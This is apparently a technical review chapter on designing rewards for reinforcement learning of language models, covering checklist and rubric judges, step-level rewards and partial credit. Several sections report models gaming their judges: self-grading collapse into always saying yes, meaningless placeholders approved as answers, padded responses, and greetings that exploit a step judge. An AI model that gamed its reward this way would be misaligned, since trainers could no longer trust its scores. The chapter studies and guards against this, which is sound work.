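A judge's mistakes go straight into the training signal, so a trainer has to know which mistakes matter. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, analysed this for prompts with several requirements. A language model first turns each prompt into a checklist of K yes-or-no questions. A judge then answers each question separately, and the reward is the share it accepts:

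$$R(x, y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \rho(x, y, c_k)$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, c_k is the k-th item, and ρ is 1 if the judge accepts the item and 0 if not. The obvious alternative is for the judge to give a single verdict on the whole response.

Dash and colleagues compare both with an ideal reward, which is 1 if the response meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The checklist is less noisy, because random errors partly cancel in an average. If the judge's errors on different items are independent, the variance of the reward is at most 1/(4K), where K is the number of items. But the checklist is biased, because it gives credit to incomplete responses.

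GPT-OSS-20B, the smaller of two judges tested on requirements that a program could check exactly, accepted only 47.7% of fully correct responses and rejected 66.2% of those with errors when it gave one verdict on the whole response. When it judged one item at a time, it accepted 87.3% of the items that were met and rejected 71.7% of those that were not. The table applies these rates to a five-item checklist and gives the error as the average squared difference from the ideal reward.

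| Response | Ideal reward | One verdict, average reward | One verdict, error | Checklist, average reward | Checklist, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all five items | 1 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| Meets four | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Meets two | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.30 |

The checklist is far more accurate on complete responses and slightly more accurate on poor ones, but much less accurate on near misses. Dash and colleagues prove that adding items doesn't fix this, because a longer checklist reduces the noise but not the bias.

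Squared error overstates the problem for GRPO, however, because subtracting the group's mean removes any upward bias shared by all attempts. The signal that remains is the gap between the scores of a complete response and a near miss, relative to the noise. With one verdict, the gap is 0.14 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so the gap is 0.29 standard deviations. With the checklist, the gap is 0.12 but the standard deviation is only about 0.16, so the gap is 0.76 standard deviations. For the larger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the gap is 0.55 standard deviations with one verdict and 0.71 with the checklist. A checklist should therefore help a lot with a weak judge and only a little with a strong one. Its advantage shrinks further if the judge misreads a response and gets several items wrong at once.

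Dash and colleagues trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with GRPO on 56,339 prompts. They tested it on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check.

| Reward | IFEval score (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 73.9 |
| One verdict, GPT-OSS-20B | 80.8 |
| Checklist, GPT-OSS-20B | 84.2 |
| One verdict, GPT-OSS-120B | 85.6 |
| Checklist, GPT-OSS-120B | 85.0 |
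| Exact checks by a program | 88.9 |

The checklist led by 3.4 points with the smaller judge and trailed by 0.6 with the larger one. Each figure comes from the best run in a search over learning rates, so the 0.6-point gap is not meaningful.

The checklist mattered about as much as the judge. In shorter runs with GPT-OSS-20B, the trained model scored 75.1% with checklists written by the small model before its training, 82.4% with checklists written by the large model DeepSeek-R1, and 85.9% with the true list of requirements. Nobody has a true list for the design of an experiment, so training on scientific problems like that would fall somewhere in the lower part of that range.

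A model that grades its own responses can raise its reward by writing better ones or by grading more leniently. When Dash and colleagues first had a model grade itself, its score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% after 400 updates, a failure they call "always-yes collapse". They then also trained the model as a judge on labelled examples, took several votes per item, and penalised acceptances on responses that failed the checklist. These changes raised the score to 77.0%, still well below the score with a separate judge.

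These requirements concern things like length, keywords and punctuation. An item such as "Did the analysis use a suitable control?" is harder to judge, so the item-level rates above probably make any judge look more accurate than it would be on such an item.

### Rubrics for open-ended science questions

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried checklists on science itself. They assembled Dr. SCI, a collection of about a million questions. For 461,000 of them a rule can verify the answer, and the other 545,000 have free-form answers. OpenAI's o3 model wrote a checklist, or rubric, for each free-form question, with 14.5 items on average. During training a small judge, Qwen3-4B, decides whether the response satisfies each item and whether its final answer matches the reference. The reward is

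$$R = \frac{w_{\text{ans}}\, j_{\text{ans}} + \sum_i w_i\, j_i}{w_{\text{ans}} + \sum_i w_i}$$

where each j is the judge's 1 or 0. The final answer has a weight of 4. Essential items weigh 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and "pitfalls", common mistakes to avoid, 0.9.

Chen and colleagues write that this keeps rubric items from making up for a wrong final answer, but their own example shows otherwise. The question asks which ancestral traits distinguish archosaurs, the group that includes crocodiles and birds, from other reptiles. Its rubric has four essential items, four important, two optional and four pitfalls, with a total weight of 11. A response that satisfies all of them but gets the final answer wrong earns 11/15, or 0.73, if avoiding a pitfall earns its weight. A response with only the right final answer earns 4/15, or 0.27.

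The pitfalls can also reward a response for leaving things out. One that never mentions hearts or bones avoids three of the four pitfalls and gains 0.18. Chen and colleagues mention an optional rule that caps the reward at 0.5 unless the answer is right. The next section covers such rules.

To compare rewards, the researchers trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on 100,000 questions under each reward. GPQA-Diamond is the multiple-choice science test from the previous section, and GPQA-General is their version of it without the answer options.

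| Reward | GPQA-Diamond (%) | GPQA-General (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.5 | 16.3 |
| Rule-checked answers, verifiable questions | 52.4 | 20.8 |
| Judge's verdict on the final answer, open questions | 42.7 | 9.8 |
| Rubric only, open questions | 48.7 | 18.7 |
| Rubric and final answer, open questions | 50.8 | 23.6 |
| Rule checks on verifiable questions, rubric and answer on 53,000 open ones | 54.2 | 24.9 |

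Training on the judge's verdict alone made the model worse. In an early run, the model learned to put a meaningless placeholder in the answer box, and the judge marked it correct. In one case, the judge quoted a complete answer about crustacean larvae that the model hadn't put in the box, then approved the response. A stricter instruction to the judge fixed this problem but left others. The judge rejected a correct definition of a type of benign tumour because it didn't list where in the body such tumours occur.

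The rubric without a final-answer term led to a milder problem, which Chen and colleagues call "partial-credit gaming". The model wrote increasingly long responses to satisfy more rubric items. After 100 updates they averaged over 8,192 tokens, against about 6,300 under rule-checked rewards. Most of the rubric's rewards also fell between 0.4 and 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.10, which rose to 0.24 when the final answer was added. Chen and colleagues argue that such bunched rewards carry a weak signal. GRPO rescales rewards to the same spread, so a narrow spread is not a problem in itself, but when the real differences between responses are small, the judge's errors account for more of the rescaled differences.

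A trainer can use the judge to cover more questions, as the last row of the table suggests. Using code checks where they exist and a judge elsewhere gave the best score on both tests, beating rule checks alone by 1.8 and 4.1 points. That run also had 53,000 extra questions, so more data may explain part of the lead.

A bigger doubt about the GPQA-General column is that what appears to be the same starting model scores 24.6% on that test elsewhere in the paper, instead of 16.3%. If the higher figure is right, none of the rubric runs raised the score much, and most lowered it. Chen and colleagues also graded GPQA-General with the instructions that the judge used in training, so a model that had learned to suit those instructions would also score higher on the test.

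### Data analysis, where every step can run and the result still be wrong

In a physics derivation, the judge can at least read every line that matters. When a model analyses data by repeatedly writing and running code, whether a step is right depends largely on what is in the data files. For example, dividing each gene's reads by the sample's total is correct if the file holds raw counts, but the same code may be wrong if someone has already normalised them with another method.

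Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, tested three existing step judges, including a 72-billion-parameter one for mathematics, on data-analysis questions. A large model attempted each question up to 16 times, and each judge chose one of the attempts. One judge raised accuracy from 32.7% to 40.0%, but none did better than taking the most common answer.

The judges missed silent errors, which give a wrong result without an error message. In one case, the model reported that it had drawn a 5.5 km risk zone around proposed roads on a map. The zone wasn't there, but the program saved the image without an error and the judge accepted the step. The judges also penalized exploration. A model that guesses a column name, gets an error and then looks up the right name has learned something about the file, but the judges scored the failed guess as a mistake.

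Qiu and colleagues then trained their own judge, DataPRM, on more than 7,000 labelled examples. It has only 4 billion parameters, but before scoring a step it can run its own code in the working environment of the model being judged, for instance to inspect a variable. It also has a middle score for errors that the model can still correct. Using DataPRM to choose among several attempts improved results by 7.21% on ScienceAgentBench and 11.28% on DABStep, two data-analysis tests. A model trained with DataPRM's scores as a reward reached 78.7% on DABench and beat models trained on final answers alone. The paper has an identifier from the publisher ACM, but its conference name is still the template's placeholder, so the identifier isn't firm evidence of peer review.

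Running code to check a step becomes hard when the step takes hours. *AdaPRA* (2026) used DataPRM to supervise agents that train machine-learning models. Repeating a step was infeasible there, so DataPRM could only examine the files the agent had produced. Most of its zero scores were for errors in the code or analysis, such as a script that failed to run, a missing file or a mismatch between the plan and the code. Some were for repeating an approach from an earlier attempt. Catching these problems is useful, but an agent could choose a bad control group without causing any of them.

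Ma aimed to reward the choice of method directly. A 14-billion-parameter data-analysis model wrote Python over up to ten turns to answer questions about two public gene-activity datasets. One kind of question was how many cells pass a quality filter, and the others were how many genes differ between groups. The right answers came from a fixed standard pipeline.

Ma added credit for each step on top of the final-answer reward. One version used three general rules, such as checking that the code ran and used real data. Another added six rules on method, such as checking that the model normalised its counts before using a test that assumes normalised data, and that it corrected for testing many genes at once. Without that correction, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 500 of 10,000 genes that don't differ. Two further versions replaced the rules with small trained judges, one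 taught with biological examples and one without. Ma trained each version for 60 updates with three random seeds and tested it on 24 held-out tasks.

| Credit for steps | Before training (%) | After training (%) | Best of seven tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (final answer only) | 12.5 | 38.9 | 55.6 |
| General rules | 22.2 | 20.8 | 50.0 |
| General rules and six rules on method | 26.4 | 33.3 | 44.4 |
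| Judge trained with biology | 15.3 | 36.1 | 52.8 |
| Judge trained without biology | 29.2 | 36.1 | 54.2 |

Ma's main result is that the rules on method beat the general rules, 33% to 21%, a gap of three tasks out of 24. The five versions started from the same model, so their scores before training should have been the same, but they differed by up to 16.7 points. The version trained with the final-answer reward had the highest final score and improved most.

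One result undermines the comparison of judges. The judge trained without biology failed to give a readable score 98% of the time, so the steps it judged earned almost no credit, yet the model trained with it finished level with the one whose judge worked. On BiomniBench, an outside test in which a Claude model graded whole analyses against expert rubrics, the model trained with the broken judge scored 43%, compared with 52% for the working judge and 25% for the final-answer reward. Ma considers this test the project's strongest evidence for supervising method. But if a judge that almost never gives a score yields most of the gain, the judge's knowledge of sound method can't be the main cause.

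The working judge was also lenient, giving invalid steps about 0.7 to 0.8 and valid ones about 0.95. Each step added up to 0.2 to the reward. If a right answer is worth 1, an attempt with ten approved steps and a wrong answer could score 2.0, more than the 1.8 for an attempt that reached the right answer in four approved steps. This may be why the model peaked after 20 updates and then declined. Ma attributes the decline to the model optimising the judge's score too far.

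Two of Ma's findings are more persuasive. With the final-answer reward, only about 37 of the 60 updates had any signal, because all six attempts in a group often failed on the hard tasks. Three of the four versions with step credit used all 60 updates. And when the biology judge chose among eight attempts at each task, the chosen attempt was right 45.8% of the time, against 18.2% for a random choice, so its choices did reflect which analyses were sound. On the longest tasks, which compare single cells, the gain was only 3 points.

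### How much of an agent's work can anyone verify?

In the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026), an independent researcher, is more pessimistic and concludes that a trainer can rarely verify an agent's intermediate states. Of the 42 papers that Zhang examined in full, 32 propose methods for handling steps whose correctness is unknown or can only be estimated. Zhang acknowledges that this count doesn't measure how often the problem occurs, because the survey only covers papers about assigning credit.

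Zhang's theoretical argument is stronger. Two different hidden situations can produce exactly the same text of an attempt, even though a step helps in one and harms in the other. A judge that sees only the text cannot tell them apart, however skilled it is. The file that may or may not hold raw counts is an example.

In that case the file itself has to be checked, which is often possible in data analysis. Ma's rules read the live variables and can detect whether a matrix still contains whole-number counts, and DataPRM can run the same kind of check. "Rarely" is therefore too strong for this field. But the rules confirm only that a normalised matrix exists before the test, and the model could still have chosen a method that suits the data badly. Ma also reports that the rule against leaking test data into training is barely implemented.

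Where such rules don't apply, Zhang asks researchers to compare the judge's scores with the effect of changing the step. To test a normalisation, for example, they would restore the state before it, substitute a different normalisation, finish the analysis and see whether the conclusion changes. This takes minutes with a small dataset. For the agents in *AdaPRA*, which can spend hours training models in each attempt, a single comparison could take most of a day, and researchers would need many comparisons to learn how far to trust the judge.

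## How can partial credit be paid without rewarding wrong conclusions?

Ma's reward for data analysis could be higher for a long wrong attempt than for a short right one, partly because it added up the credit for every step, so the total grew with the length of the attempt.

The table applies eight rules for turning verified results into a reward to the four attempts at the block problem. The checked values are 196 J, 156.8 J and 0.626 m, so attempt D, which reaches the right answer by calculating speeds, passes only the last check. The final column shows whether a group of only B and C, both wrong, would still produce an update.

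| Payment rule | A (correct) | B (loses a factor of 2) | C (forgets friction) | D (correct, uses speeds) | Advantages of A, B, C, D | Update from B and C alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1.00, −1.00, −1.00, +1.00 | no |
| Equal average of the three checks | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | +1.51, +0.30, −0.90, −0.90 | yes |
| Unbroken run from the start | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | yes |
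| Square of the unbroken run | 1 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 0 | +1.57, +0.14, −0.71, −1.00 | yes |
| Weakest check | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | no |
| Equal average, paid only if the answer is right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | +1.63, −0.82, −0.82, 0.00 | no |
| Answer worth 1, each intermediate value 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | +1.19, −0.88, −1.09, +0.78 | yes |
| Final answer, with the equal average only when every attempt is wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1.00, −1.00, −1.00, +1.00 | yes |

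Training on the equal average would reinforce B, whose answer is wrong, and would discourage D as strongly as the attempt that forgets friction. The unbroken run, which SCRL uses, scores D below C. Squaring it, as in *RefineRL*, cuts B's advantage from +0.45 to +0.14 but doesn't help D. Giving every right answer full marks would help D, though B can still score above its group's average when few attempts are right.

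Small bonuses can keep the rewards for wrong attempts below those for right ones, but the trainer has to cap their total. With 0.1 for each energy, a wrong attempt at this problem can earn at most 0.2, while a right one earns at least 1. With ten intermediate values and no cap, a wrong attempt that gets them all would earn as much as a right one that states none. Normalisation also cancels the effect of making bonuses small when every attempt in a group is wrong. For B and C alone, rewards of 0.2 and 0.1 become +1 and −1, just as 2/3 and 1/3 do. Under RLOO, the advantages would be only +0.1 and −0.1.

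### Paying for the weakest step

A chain of reasoning is only as good as its worst step, so when a judge picks the best of several finished solutions, researchers often rank each solution by its lowest step score. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to training in *Stop Summation*.

When a trainer adds up the scores so that each step gets credit for itself and everything after it, a model can learn to describe a solution without carrying it out. In one training example, a model had to rotate a complex number. It wrote three planning steps and then six calculation steps, several of them wrong. The judge's scores can be negative, and the sums from each planning step to the end of the attempt were +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82. The sums for the six calculation steps were all negative, even for the first, which the judge had scored at 0.90. Training on these sums makes planning more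 likely and calculating less likely.

Their remedy reweights each step's score r_i before adding:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

Lower scores get larger weights. As the temperature T approaches zero, the worst step keeps its score and all the others drop to zero. Steps up to and including the worst one then get a penalty, and later steps get none. Cheng and colleagues trained with T = 0.1, which would put about 82% of the weight in the complex-number example on the worst step. Even with T = 1, all nine steps in that example get a negative value, and the first wrong step gets the most negative one.

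They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 competition problems with groups of eight attempts. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests, then on the four other than the 2023 AMC.

| Reward | Five tests (%) | Without AMC 2023 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 39.5 | 37.5 |
| Final answer, known for every problem | 48.3 | 45.3 |
| Weakest step, no answers | 49.3 | 45.4 |
| Weakest step, plus known answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 | 46.0 |

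With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 accuracy had fallen to about 30%, well below where it started. With the weakest-step rule, the model never saw any answers but did as well as it did with the final-answer reward, and it reached the same accuracy on one test in about 30% of the training steps.

I would be careful with the 53.3. Nearly all of its lead comes from the AMC, where the model scored 82.5% against 60.0%. Those percentages fit a 40-question test, so the gap is nine problems. The combined reward also beat the final-answer reward on two other base models, by 3.8 and 2.7 points, so it plausibly has some benefit.

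The weakest-step rule did not stop reward hacking either. In every run that relied on the judge alone, the model eventually exploited it. In the main run this happened at step 270, when the model began to write "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The judge scores each step without information about whether another will follow, and a polite sentence contains no mistake. The reported scores come from the best saved version of each model, so they don't reflect this decline. Training stayed stable when a tenth of the problems had known answers and a separate reward for getting them right. On those problems, a greeting still earns the judge's score but not the separate reward.

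Even that safeguard failed when the researchers trained another model with the weight of the step scores doubled. At training step 361, some very long, repetitive attempts passed the answer check because they ended in the right answer, and training collapsed within five updates.

For the block problem, D's reward depends on which scores the rule takes the minimum of. If it uses the three reference checks, D earns nothing. If it uses a judge's grades for the steps D contains, D earns as much as A because all those steps are right. Graded scores can also still provide some training signal when every attempt in a group is wrong, since one attempt's worst step can be worse than another's.

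### Step credit that adds up to the outcome

A judge can also learn to score each step by how much it damages the chance of a right answer. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, call this conditional reward modelling. Their judge estimates h_t, the probability that step t is the one where the solution first goes irrecoverably wrong, given that everything before it was sound. The probability that the whole attempt of T steps is right is then

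$$S(T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1 - h_t), \qquad r_t = \log(1 - h_t), \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = \log S(T)$$

so the step rewards r_t add up to the logarithm of the estimated chance of success.

Suppose the judge gives attempt B values of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.90 for its three steps. The rewards are −0.02, −0.05 and −2.30, and the estimated chance of success is 9%. If the judge gives attempt C values of 0.02, 0.90 and 0.05, the total is the same, but the largest penalty falls on the step that ignores friction. One step at 0.90 is penalized as much as 45 steps at 0.05, so in practice the total reward is close to the reward for the weakest step alone.

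Because no step can earn more than zero, repeating a correct line or splitting it in two never raises the total. This removes the incentive for much of the padding described in earlier sections. But an empty answer also loses nothing, unless the judge has learned to mark it as a failure.

Zhang and colleagues derive the rewards from potential-based shaping, with log S as the potential. The guarantee described in the section on theory doesn't apply here, because it needs the potential to be zero after the attempt ends, and this potential keeps its final value. The link between the reward and right answers therefore depends on the judge's accuracy.

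They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards. These are averages over six mathematics tests, calculated from their results:

| Reward | Without known answers (%) | With known answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step judge | 36.9 | not reported |
| Weakest step | 42.2 | 46.7 |
| Conditional reward | 48.5 | 49.7 |
| Final answer only | not applicable | 43.7 |

The conditional reward without any known answers beat the final-answer reward by almost five points. A good part of that gap comes from the 2024 AIME, where the model solved 13 of 30 problems with the conditional reward and 9 with the final-answer reward. Adding known answers to the conditional reward lowered the 13 to 10, which gives some idea of how noisy the scores are. The paper reports one score per method.

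To learn where solutions go wrong, the judge needs training examples with the first wrong step marked, though it doesn't need many. Zhang and colleagues had it choose among 128 attempts at each of 500 problems. Its accuracy was 38.2% when trained with no marked examples, 47.6% with a tenth of the marked examples and 56.6% with all of them. Taking the most common answer gave 44.8%.

They also trained judges on questions from other fields. When the conditional judge chose among 64 attempts at each physics question, 66.4% of the chosen answers were correct, compared with 60.3% for an ordinary step judge. They did not train a model with these judges' scores, so the result shows only that the judge can recognise good physics solutions.

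### Learning step credit from successes and failures

Many scientific tasks offer no marked errors at all, only a record of which attempts succeeded. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, work from that record alone. Their method, iStar, trains a second copy of the model to prefer successful attempts over failed ones at the same task. The reward for a step is

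$$r = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{judge}}(\text{step})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{step})}$$

where the two π's are the probabilities that the trained copy and the previous version of the model give to the step, and β is a scaling constant. Steps that are typical of successes become more probable in the copy and earn a positive reward. Nobody has to label a step as right or wrong.

The trainer normalises these step rewards across all the steps in the group and adds them, with a weight α, to the ordinary advantage from the outcome:

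$$A = A_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha A_{\text{step}}$$

On WebShop, where a model has to find and buy a product on a simulated website, this raised the success rate from 77.4% to 86.5%, averaged over three runs. On a box-pushing puzzle it rose from 86.3% to 91.7%. (A third test, of social conversations, looks more impressive than it is. The paper's gains of "14%" and "48%" are 0.14 and 0.48 points on a ten-point scale.)

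How the trainer combines the two signals seems to matter. Success on WebShop was 81.3% when the researchers merged the step rewards into the outcome reward before computing advantages, and 89.1% when they kept the two separate, though both figures come from single runs. They conclude that step credit should depend on final success, but iStar still gives step credit to failed attempts. When every attempt in a group fails, the outcome term is zero, but the step term still drives an update. The damage is limited because the step scores come from comparing successes with failures, and because the copy keeps learning as the model changes, which a fixed judge can't do. However, if the model never succeeds at any task, there are no pairs to learn from.

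### Credit only when every attempt is wrong

The most direct protection is to withhold credit from every wrong answer, as Xie and colleagues did, but the credit then adds no signal on problems where every sampled attempt fails. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found that, for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, such problems made up 45.6% of MATH and 82.9% of a harder collection. After one pass of GRPO training, the shares were still 39.9% and 78.2%.

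If a group contains both right and wrong attempts, VeriGate uses only the final-answer reward. It uses the judge's step scores only when every attempt in the group is wrong.

Suppose a group of 16 contains one attempt like A, five like B and ten like C. Under the equal average, A's advantage is +2.56 and each B's is +0.92, so the five Bs have a combined advantage almost twice that of the one correct attempt. Under VeriGate, A's advantage is +3.87 and every other attempt's is −0.26. An attempt like B can get a positive advantage from its two energies only when no attempt in the group solves the problem.

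When every attempt in a group is wrong, each step gets the sum of its score and all later scores in the attempt. The trainer then subtracts the average of these sums across the group and divides by their standard deviation. If the judge scores the steps of attempt B 1, 1, 0 and those of attempt C 1, 0, 0, the sums are 2, 1, 0 for B and 1, 0, 0 for C. B's steps then get +1.79, +0.45 and −0.89, and C's get +0.45, −0.89 and −0.89. The correct energies become more likely and both mistakes less likely.

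The researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with and without this rule. The averages over their six mathematics tests are:

| Training reward | Average (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO, final answer only | 24.8 |
| Dr. GRPO, a variant also without step credit | 26.6 |
| Product of the step scores, in every group | 10.0 |
| Product of the step scores, only in all-wrong groups | 26.7 |
| VeriGate's step credit, in every group | 21.7 |
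| VeriGate's step credit, only in all-wrong groups | 27.8 |

Restricting the judge to groups in which every attempt was wrong made by far the largest difference, 16.7 points when its scores became a single reward per attempt and 6.1 points when each step received credit. The gain over ordinary GRPO is a modest 3.0 points, and Dr. GRPO achieves more than half of that gain without a judge. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the gain was 1.6 points. The paper's headline figures of 20% and 12% are averages of relative gains, which small tests inflate. For example, solving three AIME problems instead of two counts as a 50% improvement.

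One weakness of the design is that it switches to the judge on the hardest problems, where Agrawal and colleagues found the judge least reliable. Its scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH, but many correct solutions got low scores on the harder collection.

The other is padding. The paper proves that raising or rescaling all the summed scores in a group equally has no effect on the advantages, but padding can raise one attempt's scores above the others'. VeriGate counts each paragraph as a step, so if C spread its one correct calculation over three paragraphs, its opening would get an advantage of +1.78 and B's opening only +0.83, although B is closer to a solution. VPPO's model learned to split its steps in this way.

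A further experiment used only the 2,969 MATH problems that the small model still failed on every attempt after one pass of training. When trained on these alone, the model averaged 14.9% on the six tests with GRPO and 24.7% with VeriGate, so the judge's signal helped. On the hard problems themselves, a second judge found that the model wrote better steps, but the share of right answers stayed near 1.6%.

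### A near miss that pays 0.6

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* includes a small study of a single competition problem that shows both outcomes of rewarding a wrong answer. The task is to count the pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 for which 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), and setting each factor to zero gives 67 and 51 solutions, respectively. Both sets include (0, 0), so the right answer is 117, but a solver who forgets the overlap gets 118.

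In *Demystifying*, a judge looked for five milestones, from setting up the factorisation to subtracting the overlap, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. The rewards increase because a model given equal rewards for each step might settle for the first three and stop. A right answer earns 1, regardless of which milestones the attempt reached. The wrong answer 118 earns 0.6, as much as all five milestones together. A wrong attempt loses 0.3 for repetition, more than the 0.2 it can earn from the first three milestones, so a model gains nothing by repeating easy steps. An attempt that doesn't put its answer in a box loses 0.5, and no attempt can score below zero.

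Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts. After training with the final-answer reward, it solved the problem in 10.2% of attempts, and after training with the milestone reward, in 92.2%. The researchers also trained a version of the model to avoid the right solution, so that it started at 0%. Under the milestone reward, this version's average reward rose to about 0.6, but its solve rate stayed at 0%.

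The paper interprets the climb as relearning from intermediate steps, which may be right. But 0.6 is also the most a wrong attempt can earn, so an average close to it means that nearly every attempt earned the maximum reward for a wrong answer. The ordinary model avoided this, presumably because it sampled the right answer often enough for the extra 0.4 to take effect. This agrees with the analysis by Shang and colleagues, in which a highly rewarded near miss holds a model back when correct responses are very rare.

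The study used one problem for both training and testing, with a reward written for that problem by people who knew its typical mistake. It shows what such a reward can do but provides little evidence about how often a trainer could write one.

### What to watch during training

Most trainers look first at the average reward, but under partial credit it can rise even if the model gets no more problems fully right. Trainers should therefore plot the share of fully right attempts, s, separately from the average credit of the wrong ones, w. If a right attempt earns 1, the average reward is s + (1 − s)w. A rise from 0.30 to 0.55 could mean that w went from 0.22 to 0.50 while s stayed at 10%, or that s went from 10% to 42% while w stayed at 0.22.

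Cheng and colleagues recorded the final-answer reward even in runs that didn't use it for training. At step 270 it fell sharply while the judge's total kept rising. Checking answers on a small sample of problems would be enough to detect this drop.

When there are no answers to check, the text can still provide clues that training is going wrong. In the runs by Zhang and colleagues, ordinary step judges gave ever higher rewards as the attempts grew longer and a measure of repetition neared its maximum, while accuracy fell. Attempts can become too short as well, as with the greetings. Cheng and colleagues also had a model that put its whole solution into one enormous step, because their formula at the time penalised attempts with more steps. A sudden rise or fall in the length or number of steps is therefore worth checking.

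Another safeguard is to score the model with a second judge that plays no part in training. On the hard MATH problems, Agrawal and colleagues compared VeriGate with the reward that multiplies the step scores. The model trained with the multiplied reward scored 0.51 with the judge used in training but 0.03 with an outside judge, while the VeriGate model scored 0.20 and 0.14. Their right-answer rates were almost identical, so only the outside judge's scores showed that the first model had learned to satisfy the training judge specifically.

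It is harder to decide how long to wait when partial credit rises and full solutions don't. A gap between the two curves can be an early stage of learning. In iStar's runs, step rewards rose before task success did, and in the Manufactoria puzzles, full solutions rose sharply only long after the warm-up. The level at which partial credit stops rising is more informative. A designer can calculate in advance the highest reward a wrong attempt can get, which is 2/3 for the block problem under the equal average and 0.6 for the AIME problem. If the average reward levels off at that number while s stays at zero, the model has probably settled on the near miss, and continuing to reward the same steps gives it no incentive to change.
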